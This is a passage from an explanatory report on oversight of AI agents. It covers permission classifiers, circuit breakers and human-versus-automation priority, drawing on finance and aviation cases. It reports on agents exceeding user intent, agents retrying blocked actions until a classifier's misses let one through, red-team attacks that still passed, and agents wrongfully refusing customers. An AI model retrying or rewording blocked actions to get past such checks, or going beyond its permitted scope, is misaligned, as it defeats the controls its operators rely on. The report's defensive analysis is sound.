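In the March design, an unattended run ended at either limit because there was nobody to ask. Anthropic's current documentation describes a more permissive design, in which Claude keeps working after an action is blocked. A few false alarms therefore don't end a long task, but a determined or confused agent gets more chances to do harm. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of harmful attempts and judges each one independently. An agent that tries three variations of a harmful action has a 43% chance of getting at least one through, and with 20 variations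 the chance is 98%. The real risk is probably lower, because a classifier that catches one variation will often catch the others, and most agents aren't trying to defeat it. For payments, the retailer would still do better to suspend an agent that keeps proposing blocked refunds.

A blocked agent can correct its mistake if the gate tells it how to comply. Palumbo and colleagues tested a group of agents that assess drug safety and were supposed to get a supervisor agent's approval before reading data from the US Food and Drug Administration. The agents broke this rule in all 15 trials without enforcement and followed it in all 15 with a gate, because each blocked agent asked for approval and tried again. The gate added about eight seconds on average, and the agents' answers were correct in every trial with or without it.

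### False alarms and misses

In March, Anthropic measured auto mode's false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks) on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. It measured the miss rate (the share of harmful actions that get through) on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Check | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
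| Quick verdict, then reasoning if flagged | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some harmful actions the first look had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat approval of an earlier action as permission for a similar one.

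With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, and the classifier may miss harmful actions more often when nobody notices them. The 11% miss rate in the later experiment with testers isn't directly comparable, because the experimenters chose commands that were clearly dangerous.

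How useful these rates are depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. With a miss rate of 17%, the gate misses about three of the harmful actions and blocks about 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,980 harmless actions, or about 40. So fewer than a third of the blocked actions are harmful, even though the gate allows 99.6% of harmless actions.

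| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Harmful actions that get through | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 40 | 4% |
| 20 | 3 | 40 | 29% |
| 200 | 34 | 39 | 81% |

In the first two rows, a person who had to review every block would mostly see false alarms and might start approving the blocked actions without checking them. That is a good reason to let the agent try another approach before involving a person. The quick verdict alone would produce many more false alarms. With 20 harmful actions, it would let through about one instead of three, but block almost 850 harmless ones.

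Harmful actions are far more common at the retailer, where 30 of each hour's 330 paid refunds are bad. If a refund gate had auto mode's error rates, it would stop about 25 of the bad refunds and one good one. Almost every block would be correct, so sending every blocked refund to a reviewer would make sense. Nobody has shown that a refund gate can achieve these rates, though, and a false photograph may be much harder to recognise than a dangerous command.

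The same arithmetic makes the number of blocks a poor measure of a gate's value. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is doing useful work. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of a false alarm. To judge the gate's value, Gusto would need to know how many of its blocks were correct.

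### Rules that the gate doesn't know

An independent test in November 2026 produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and two rival agents on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments without saying whose files it may delete. The agent should delete only the user's own.

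Claude Code's classifier let through 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 that were within it. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions twice more, it let through 10 the first time and 16 the second, whereas a fixed rule would have given the same answers each time.

These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because the tests measured different things. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. People often leave such rules out of their requests, so the results may be a fair warning about how a gate performs with vague instructions, although it seems harsh to count these as classifier errors when nobody had supplied the rules.

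Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which files or other items the agent could change. On the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-alarm rate from 42% to 2%. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the clearer requests, none of them attempted an out-of-scope action. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real manager's instructions might not be.

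Replacing the classifier's model with a stronger one didn't reliably help, and giving the classifier more information helped only after the rules were clear. In a separate comparison covering several models, stating the scope reduced the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and also showing the classifier the results of the agent's earlier actions reduced it to 2%. This suggests that withholding those results makes auto mode's classifier somewhat less accurate. However, none of the results in this comparison contained an attacker's instructions, which are the main reason Anthropic withholds results from the classifier.

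If the head of customer service tells the refund agent to "compensate everyone affected by Tuesday's delivery problems", neither the agent nor the gate can reliably determine who qualifies. The instruction "refund the delivery charge on orders that were due on Tuesday and arrived late" is much easier to enforce. The retailer could turn it into a fixed rule, because its records contain the dates and the charges.

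Adding rules can make a gate interrupt more harmless actions. If a gate applies 23 rules to every action and each wrongly objects to 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt about 21% of them, assuming the errors are independent. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) found this effect in tests of AI models on 23 rules with one-sentence definitions. The eight leading models gave false alarms on 1.2% to 2.7% of individual checks, but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

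Examples of what each rule did and didn't cover made a large difference. An example can show, for instance, whether a rule against permanently deleting data covers moving a file to the trash. With examples, one leading model interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions instead of 30.6%, and detected 98.2% of the hazards instead of 89.3%. Beno works for a company that sells this kind of gate and used artificial data, so the rates may not carry over to real use. The retailer should likewise write down borderline cases, such as whether "unworn" includes shoes that a customer has tried on indoors.

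### Evidence from real use

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is the closest thing to evidence that auto mode reduces harm in practice. Among these sessions, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 was equivalent to deleting rows from a live database. Harm was also less common in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

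Besides the users' choice of mode, the biggest problem is that both percentages cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged 3% of auto-mode sessions but only 1% of manual ones, serious harm in flagged sessions would affect 7.2 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions and 6.3 of every 10,000 manual ones, reversing the result. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the comparison can't show which mode is safer overall. It also covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

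Anthropic also had outside testers attack auto mode and strengthened it in response, but some attacks still got through. The evidence supports using auto mode where there would otherwise be no checks or where people approve actions out of habit, but not as a replacement for a careful reviewer.

### Gates in customer service

Outside coding, Palumbo and colleagues tested fixed rules on agents serving simulated airline and retail customers, with tasks that included cancellations, refunds and payments. The agents always had the company's full policy in their prompts. In half the trials, software also checked each action against a version of the policy written as code. One rule blocked a booking with checked bags if the customer hadn't asked for any. Other rules tracked how the customer had originally paid for each order.

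The rules raised the share of tasks that agents completed correctly in all four attempts from 58% to 67% for the airline and from 72% to 75% for the shop. Almost all of the airline's improvement came from tasks where the gate had blocked an action. One of the three AI models did worse on the airline tasks with the gate than without it, which would be due to chance if Palumbo and colleagues' explanation is right. With 32 agents working at once, a typical check took less than a thousandth of a second, fast enough for the retailer to apply such rules to every refund.

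Fixed rules work well for dates and amounts, but they can't easily establish whether a customer agreed to something. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate in which ordinary code checks facts in the company's records and an AI model answers specific questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation. The model's answer can trigger an objection only when the model is at least 95% confident that a requirement hasn't been met.

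With this system, all eight AI models tested on telecoms problems became more consistent. The share of problems they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 17 percentage points. On airline customers' problems, four models improved on that measure and two got worse. The system also gave agents extra chances to correct their work, so the improvement may not be due to the checks alone.

This gate is unsuitable for payments because, after sending an action back twice, it lets the agent's next proposal through without a check. This prevents the agent from getting stuck in a loop, but an agent that kept proposing a bad refund would eventually pay it. The retailer should send the case to a person instead.

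Running the gate before an agent gives up could help with wrongful refusals, which the retailer's original controls would have missed. In the telecoms tests, the gate also ran when an agent was about to give up or transfer the customer, and it checked whether the agent had tried all the required steps. Before a refusal, the retailer's gate could check that the agent has looked for the warehouse scan and asked for any missing photograph. But this kind of check can be too sensitive. The researchers switched it off for the airline because it flagged 26% of transfers in cases that agents had otherwise handled correctly.

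Some requirements can't be checked in advance. *PolicyGuide* (2026) analyses a telecoms policy that requires an agent to confirm that a bill's status has changed to "paid" before telling the customer. A gate can check beforehand that the bill is overdue and that the customer has accepted the payment request, but the status doesn't change until the payment has gone through. Likewise, the bank may still reject a $40 refund to the right card after the retailer's gate has approved it. The retailer can find out whether the customer received the money only by checking after the payment.

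## Which feedback loops limit damage when nobody is watching?

A feedback loop repeats four steps: measuring a result, comparing it with a limit, acting if it is outside the limit, and measuring again to check whether the action worked. The retailer's spending breaker, with its limit of $18,000 an hour, covers the first three steps, but the fourth is easy to leave out. If the agent can still issue store credit after the breaker blocks card payments, the retailer will find out only by measuring again.

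How much damage a fault does depends largely on how long the loop takes:

damage ≈ rate of loss × (time to detect the fault + time to stop it)

The fault that makes the refund agent approve every claim raises payouts from $200 to $400 a minute, and the extra $200 goes to bad claims. If an employee checks the payouts once an hour, a fault that starts just after one check can cost $12,000 by the next. If the employee then needs five minutes to work out how to switch the agent off, the delay costs another $1,000.

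The retailer's original breaker can do even worse than the hourly check, because its counter resets every hour. If the fault starts just after 2:30, that hour's payouts fall just short of $18,000 by 3:00, and the new count takes another 45 minutes to reach that amount. By then the retailer has lost about $15,000.

A better breaker trips when payouts in any ten minutes reach $3,000, which is also 1.5 times the normal amount. Five minutes into the fault, the last ten minutes include $1,000 of payouts from before the fault and $2,000 from after it began, so the breaker trips when the retailer has lost $1,000.

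The formula applies only when money is lost at a steady rate, but losses can speed up as a fraud spreads. Suppose people share a trick for fooling the agent, and the losses start at $10 a minute and double every ten minutes. The retailer loses about $1,000 in the first half-hour and about $9,100 in the first hour, so doubling the delay from 30 minutes to an hour multiplies the damage by nine.

### Setting the limit

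A lower limit stops the fault sooner, but it also stops the agent when nothing is wrong, because honest claims don't arrive evenly. The table assumes that every refund is $40 and that claims arrive at random around a steady average.

| Limit for any ten minutes | Time to stop the fault | Lost to bad claims | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,600 | 3 minutes | $600 | About 14 a day |
| $3,000 | 5 minutes | $1,000 | About five a week |
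| $3,400 | 7 minutes | $1,400 | About three a year |

The $3,400 limit looks like the best of these. It costs $400 more each time the fault occurs, but it avoids more than 250 false stops a year. A 15-minute stop would delay about 75 legitimate refunds. A real retailer would have more false stops than the table shows, because refunds vary in size and some hours are busier.

The retailer can improve on all three limits by counting consecutive approvals instead. The agent normally pays half of all requests, so it will very rarely approve 20 in a row. A breaker that trips after 20 consecutive approvals would stop the fault in about two minutes, at a cost of $400, and would trip by chance only two or three times a year. However, a product recall could also trip it by bringing in a long run of valid claims.

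None of these breakers would reliably catch the smaller leak of 30 bad claims an hour, because it raises ten-minute payouts only to $2,200. But the leak raises the share of requests the agent pays, from 50% to 55%. Over a day's 14,400 requests, chance alone would rarely move that share by more than one percentage point, so a daily comparison would detect the leak within about a day. This is a good reason to run a slower loop for small faults alongside a fast one for large faults.

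### Knight Capital's missing stop

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that the software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of positions it didn't want and lost more than $460 million on them.

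The cause was a broken feedback loop. Knight's software split each customer order into smaller ones. Until 2003, Knight used a function that counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. In 2012, a faulty software release reactivated the function on one of eight servers, and it kept sending orders because it no longer had a working count. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the function.

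Knight measured the damage as it happened. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account when the market opened. Knight had given that account a $2 million limit but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. Its monitoring screen didn't display limits or send alerts, so an employee had to remember the limit, notice the breach and find the cause while the orders continued.

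Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have tripped almost immediately. That limit may have been too low for an automatic stop, since the account also held positions from other sources. But even a $200 million limit would have tripped in about 80 seconds, by which time Knight would have lost around $14 million if the losses had built up evenly.

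Knight also had a warning before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. Knight hadn't set these messages up as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

US law already required brokers to have an automatic stop. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or that exceed reasonable limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period.

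The firm-wide threshold combines a gate with a feedback loop, because the broker has to keep a running total of earlier orders to know whether it can accept the next one. The rule also requires the broker to keep its financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control". The retailer should likewise ensure that the refund agent can't change the breaker's limit or reset its counter.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described this as its first enforcement action under the rule. The case is strong evidence that a missing stop can be ruinous, but it can't show how many losses the rule has prevented at other brokers.

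### Other ways to limit the damage

A breaker reduces the time a fault lasts. The retailer can also reduce the rate of loss or give itself time to cancel payments.

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time. Suppose the agent usually approves five refunds a minute, and the payment system processes at most seven. During the fault, the agent approves ten a minute and half are bad, so the cap cuts the loss from $200 to $140 a minute. But seven $40 refunds a minute come to only $2,800 in ten minutes, so the $3,000 breaker would never trip, and the fault could continue all night, losing $8,400 an hour. To avoid this, the breaker should count every refund the agent attempts, not only those that go through.

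Staged release means letting a new version of the agent handle a small share of requests first. If the new version handles a random 5% of requests and wrongly approves them all, the retailer loses $600 an hour instead of the $12,000 it would lose at full release. Total payouts barely change, so to notice the error the retailer has to compare payouts on those requests with payouts on the rest.

How much money a staged release saves depends on how the retailer detects the fault. If it waits for 20 approvals in a row, the small group takes 40 minutes to produce them instead of two minutes, and the retailer loses the same $400. Staged release is much more useful when the evidence takes a fixed time to arrive. Suppose a new version would wrongly refuse 100 customers an hour, and the first complaints arrive after two days. A full release would affect 4,800 customers by then, while a release to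 5% would affect 240.

Knight had also released its software in stages, a few servers at a time from July 27. However, the trading programme it was written for didn't start until August 1, so the early stages probably had little chance of revealing the fault. A technician had missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident.

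Automatic rollback returns an agent to its previous version when results get worse. This is often sensible, but Knight's manual rollback made things worse. Its staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers still contained the old function, and incoming orders still carried the setting that activated it, so the seven servers began to malfunction too.

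Rolling back to an earlier version of the refund agent could be unsafe if the warehouse has since changed its codes for returned parcels. The retailer should therefore test the old version against current records, and stop payments before switching to it. Rolling back also won't fix a fault in the warehouse records or recover money the agent has already paid.

Delayed execution can save that money. Suppose the retailer holds every refund for two hours. When the breaker trips five minutes into the fault, the 25 bad refunds are still waiting with 25 good ones, and the retailer can cancel the bad ones. One employee would need two and a half hours to recheck all 50 claims, which is longer than the hold, so the breaker has to freeze the waiting payments as well as stop the agent. Card refunds often take days to arrive anyway, so many customers wouldn't notice the delay. But a two-hour hold does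 little against a leak that takes a day to detect.

### When the monitoring goes silent

If the program that totals payouts crashes, its last reading may stay at a reassuring $2,000 while the agent pays every claim. The payment system should therefore stop paying if it hasn't received a fresh total for, say, a minute. Some trains apply the same principle with a handle that stops the train if the driver lets go.

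Late data can be as dangerous as no data. Knight's monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports were inaccurate just when staff needed them. Each reading should include the time it was taken, so that the payment system can reject old ones.

Another option is to give the agent a $1,000 allowance, which the monitor renews only after checking recent payouts. If the monitor fails, the money runs out after about five minutes of normal trading, or two and a half minutes if the agent is approving everything.

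Stopping whenever the monitor fails also interrupts service. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time would still halt refunds for about 43 minutes a month. Customers can wait that long for a refund, but other services may be more dangerous to stop than to leave running. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members of this expert group questioned whether a kill switch, which shuts a system down completely, could unintentionally disrupt critical functions. It may be better to switch such a service to a simpler backup or a much lower spending limit.

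### The five-second pause

Even a very short stop can help. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share and futures prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, investigated the causes in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level, add to the danger in a falling market because each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME, the Chicago futures exchange, had an automatic "stop logic" to interrupt such a cascade, and it paused trading for five seconds at 2:45 p.m.

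*special report cftc and sec hold first meeting joint advisory committee*, from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, covers the CFTC staff's data. In the worst half-hour, trading in the E-mini, a popular share-index future, was ten times its average level. After the five-second pause, the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting in the market stayed much lower than before. The pause seems to have interrupted the fall without fully restoring the market, although one event can't show what would have happened without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

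CME's pause could end automatically because other traders had time to place new orders, but a broken refund agent will still be broken after five seconds or five minutes. If the retailer's breaker restarted the agent every five minutes with the counter at zero, the fault would cost $1,500 in the seven and a half minutes before the breaker tripped again. Counting the pauses, that is about $7,200 an hour. This is a good reason to require two panel members to approve a restart, as the retailer's table of decision rights does.

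They also have to restart it gradually. After a 15-minute stop, honest customers are waiting for about $3,000 in refunds. If the agent pays them all at once, the breaker trips again, even though nothing is wrong.

### How a loop can make things worse

A breaker can measure the wrong thing. Payouts are a convenient proxy for bad decisions, but a poor one when errors cancel out. For example, a fault could make the agent pay all 300 bad claims each hour and refuse all 300 good ones. Payouts would stay at $200 a minute and the agent would still pay half of all requests, so every breaker described so far would miss the fault. To catch it, the retailer would have to measure whether the decisions were correct, by checking a sample of them or by tracking appeals.

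A loop can also react too strongly. Suppose the retailer's software adjusts the gate once an hour to keep payouts near $12,000, and payouts are $1,000 too high. The table shows how far payouts are from the target after each adjustment.

| Size of the correction | After one hour | After two hours | After three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gap | $500 too high | $250 too high | $125 too high |
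| The whole gap | On target | On target | On target |
| 1.5 times the gap | $500 too low | $250 too high | $125 too low |
| 2.5 times the gap | $1,500 too low | $2,250 too high | $3,375 too low |

In the last row, each correction creates a larger error than the one it was meant to fix, so the gate alternates between refusing honest customers and paying doubtful claims.

Old data make this problem worse. If the software corrects the whole gap using hour-old figures, it keeps correcting an error it has already fixed, and payouts swing indefinitely between $1,000 too high and $1,000 too low. Correcting half the gap would still bring payouts back to the target, but more slowly. Corrections should therefore be smaller when measurements are slow. Even so, payouts are a bad target for automatic adjustment, because they should rise when more customers have valid claims.

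Two automated systems can also amplify each other, as stop-loss orders do. Suppose customers use AI agents that share successful claims, and each bad refund leads to 0.5 more on average. A hundred bad refunds then lead to 50 more, then 25, and eventually to a total of 200. If each leads to 0.9 more, the total is 1,000. If each leads to one or more, the total keeps growing until the retailer stops payments.

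### What financial regulators want for AI agents

Regulators worry about this kind of amplification in financial markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was using simulations to study "herding" among AI agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank, Breeden (2026) said that agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could make prices more volatile in a crisis. Each firm's agent might still look safe when the firm tests it alone.

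Like IMDA, Breeden thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve every agent action. She raised the possibility of market-wide controls, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. For now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so the Bank is preparing for a problem that has not yet appeared on a large scale. In September 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for a kill switch without waiting for regulation.

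Members of the Bank's AI consortium discussed how agents may shorten the time between decisions so much that kill switches and circuit breakers struggle to keep up. This is a strong argument against a kill switch that a person has to press. An automatic limit on every order, like those in Rule 15c3-5, is less vulnerable to this problem because the software has to check the limit before each order goes out.

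Other regulators have mostly addressed individual firms. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, suggests in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) that firms consider how to track agents' actions and how to set "guardrails" that restrict them. FINRA's existing rules still apply whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 15c3-5 likewise makes no exception for orders from an AI agent.

The Swiss financial regulator FINMA wants firms to control what autonomous AI systems can access and to monitor how they operate, according to EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026). The DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator that creates no new requirements, also covers what happens after a stop, including how firms complete unfinished work and reconcile the results. At the retailer, a breaker might trip after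 the agent has marked a refund as paid but before the money has left. Unless someone compares the refund and payment records, the customer may never get the money.

### Fast loops and slow loops

A circuit breaker can act within minutes because people have already chosen its limit. Deciding whether that limit is still right takes longer and needs human judgement. Rule 15c3-5 requires both kinds of loop. A broker's controls must reject excessive orders immediately, and the broker must review those controls at least once a year, have its chief executive certify them and fix any problems promptly.

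Knight learned little from its reviews. Its first assessment listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Five months later, the chief executive signed a certificate that, through a drafting error, confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

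After each incident, the retailer's panel should therefore ask which other faults the same controls would have missed. It can also test the breaker every month by simulating a fault with payments switched off and timing how long the agent takes to stop. If the breaker takes 12 minutes to trip instead of the intended five, a real fault would cost about $2,400 instead of $1,000.

The panel also has to adjust the limit as the business changes. If legitimate refunds double after Christmas, normal payouts will reach $4,000 every ten minutes, and a $3,000 limit will keep stopping the agent. The panel could approve a higher limit that expires automatically in January.

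The software can safely lower the limit on its own, at the risk of some extra false stops, but a person should approve any increase. Letting the software set the limit each week at 1.5 times the previous week's average would be easier, but a gradual rise in bad refunds would then raise the limit too. If bad refunds increased payouts by 10% a week, payouts would almost double in seven weeks without tripping the breaker. By then, the retailer would be losing nearly as much per minute as it would if the agent approved every claim.

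## Who should prevail when a person and an automated check disagree?

Suppose the spending breaker stops refunds on the morning after a product recall. The shift manager expects high payouts because of the recall and wants to restart the agent immediately. The manager is probably right, but would be just as confident if a fault had also started that morning, and restarting the agent would then remove the only limit on the loss.

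An organisation can settle such disagreements in advance with one of four rules:

| Rule | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| The person always prevails | A reviewer can release any refund that the gate has blocked |
| The check prevails within a narrow range | Nobody can release a refund for more than the customer paid |
| Either can stop, and both must agree to proceed | A refund goes out only if the gate and a reviewer both accept it |
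| A third party decides | A second reviewer settles any disagreement between the gate and the first |

The next table compares versions of these rules for the 330 refunds that the agent wants to pay each hour, 30 of which are bad. The gate has auto mode's error rates from March (it misses 17% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones). Each reviewer blocks 59.6% of bad refunds and 5.9% of good ones, the same rates as Yan's participants. The figures assume that the gate and the reviewers all make mistakes independently.

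| Rule | Bad refunds paid | Good refunds blocked | Cases for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate always prevails | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| A reviewer can release blocked refunds | 15 | Almost none | 26 |
| Either can stop a refund | 2 | 19 | 304 |
| A second reviewer settles disagreements | 7 | 1 | 362 |

Letting a reviewer overrule the gate triples the number of bad payments. The reviewer releases ten of the 25 bad refunds that the gate caught, which costs $400 an hour, and correctly releases about one honest customer's refund.

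The override looks much better when most of the gate's blocks are mistakes. In the earlier example with two harmful actions in 10,000, the gate blocks about 40 harmless actions and fewer than two harmful ones. The same reviewer would release about 38 of the harmless actions and, on average, fewer than one harmful action. A reviewer may also have evidence that the gate lacks, such as a courier's proof of delivery. Before letting reviewers overrule the gate, the retailer should therefore find out how often its blocks are correct and what additional evidence reviewers have.

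### Stopping and proceeding

An organisation can give many people the right to stop an action and only a few the right to force it through. This makes sense for refunds, because a retailer can pay a wrongly stopped $40 refund the next day but may never recover the money if a reviewer wrongly releases it.

Suppose a reviewer sees several strange refusals and suspects the fault that the payout breakers miss, in which the agent pays every bad claim and refuses every good one. At $200 a minute, stopping refunds for 15 minutes saves $3,000 if the reviewer is right. If the reviewer is wrong, about 75 honest customers wait longer, which costs the retailer $75, assuming $1 per delay. The stop is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is more than about 2.5%, or 1 in 40, so managers shouldn't reprimand staff for reasonable false alarms.

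This argument depends on having a safe way to stop. A refund can be delayed while someone investigates, but two aircraft on a collision course can't stop, and their pilots have no time to ask a third party. Aviation rules therefore have to specify in advance whose instruction pilots should follow, and accident reports describe what happens when this is unclear.

### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

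On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, an onboard system that detects other aircraft from their radio signals and instructs pilots to climb or descend if there is an imminent risk of collision. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate to give compatible instructions.

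*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the next minute. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew continued to follow the controller, although the copilot questioned the descent twice. The aircraft collided while both were descending, and all 71 people on board died.

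Either the controller or TCAS could have kept the aircraft apart. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so letting each crew decide which to follow could be worse than having all crews follow the same one, whichever it is.

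The controller couldn't resolve the disagreement because he didn't know about it. TCAS didn't transmit its instructions to the ground, and he missed the Boeing crew's radio message, which partly overlapped a call from another aircraft. He was working alone at two workstations during maintenance. The maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he didn't know it was off.

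The rules for pilots were contradictory. In 1997 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had circulated training guidance telling pilots to follow TCAS when a controller's instructions conflicted with it. But ICAO's main operating procedures left the choice to the pilot, and the Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller. After the accident, ICAO reminded governments of the 1997 guidance in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), which uses the name ACAS for systems like TCAS.

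The same conflict between a controller's instruction and TCAS had already caused two large airliners to nearly collide over Japan in January 2001, injuring people on board. Investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

### What changed after Überlingen

In August 2002, ICAO asked governments to take urgent action to make the priority of TCAS clear. It then amended its procedures, as ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes. The new text in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations* requires pilots to:

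- follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even against the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft
- never manoeuvre in the opposite direction
- change course no more than necessary
- tell the controller as soon as their workload allows
- return promptly to the controller's instructions once the danger has passed

FlightGlobal explains that TCAS takes priority partly because its information is faster and more accurate than the controller's radar. However, warnings about a stall, sudden changes in wind or the ground still come before TCAS.

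ICAO also kept a sentence protecting the pilot's "best judgement and full authority". The BFU criticised this wording because it gave pilots a freedom that didn't fit how TCAS works. It accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but argued that in practice the pilot has no better basis for that decision than TCAS. The argument is strong when two aircraft are seconds apart at night. It would be much weaker if the pilot could see that following the instruction would cause another accident. The exception for endangering the aircraft covers this case.

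### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of giving a machine too much power. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS to keep the feel of the controls within the regulations. When the wings met the air at a steep angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. False readings from a sensor activated it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

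The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), the pilots could counter MCAS with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset the system, which pushed the nose down again after five seconds. Each MCAS command moved the tail surface by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. Repeated commands could therefore add up until the pilots could no longer compensate with the control column alone.

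Lion Air's pilots also had little chance of understanding what was happening. Indonesian investigators found that the flight manual and crew training contained no information about MCAS, according to the Phnom Penh Post. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS. The warning for disagreement between the two sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

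After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure. A second aircraft crashed four months later. The FAA eventually required a design in which safe flight doesn't depend on how quickly the crew carries out such a procedure. Organisations should be similarly cautious about relying on staff to notice and override a faulty check in time.

The Lion Air crash had causes besides MCAS. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors. One problem was that a repair had left the replacement sensor miscalibrated, and nobody had noticed the error.

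Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares the readings from the two sensors and doesn't activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and a limit on its commands leaves the pilots enough control to fly the aircraft. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, so when they disagree, the sensible response is for MCAS to do nothing and leave the pilots in control.

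### A machine that takes over briefly

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a much better record. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns or become so absorbed in a task that they fly into the ground. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and warns the pilot if a crash is likely. If the pilot doesn't respond, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs and then returns control.

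Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the Air Force's magazine, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness and dropped from more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. The student was less than four seconds from the ground when an automatic system recovered the aircraft. The system's three requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that saved pilots would still be a burden if it regularly interrupted low flying or combat.

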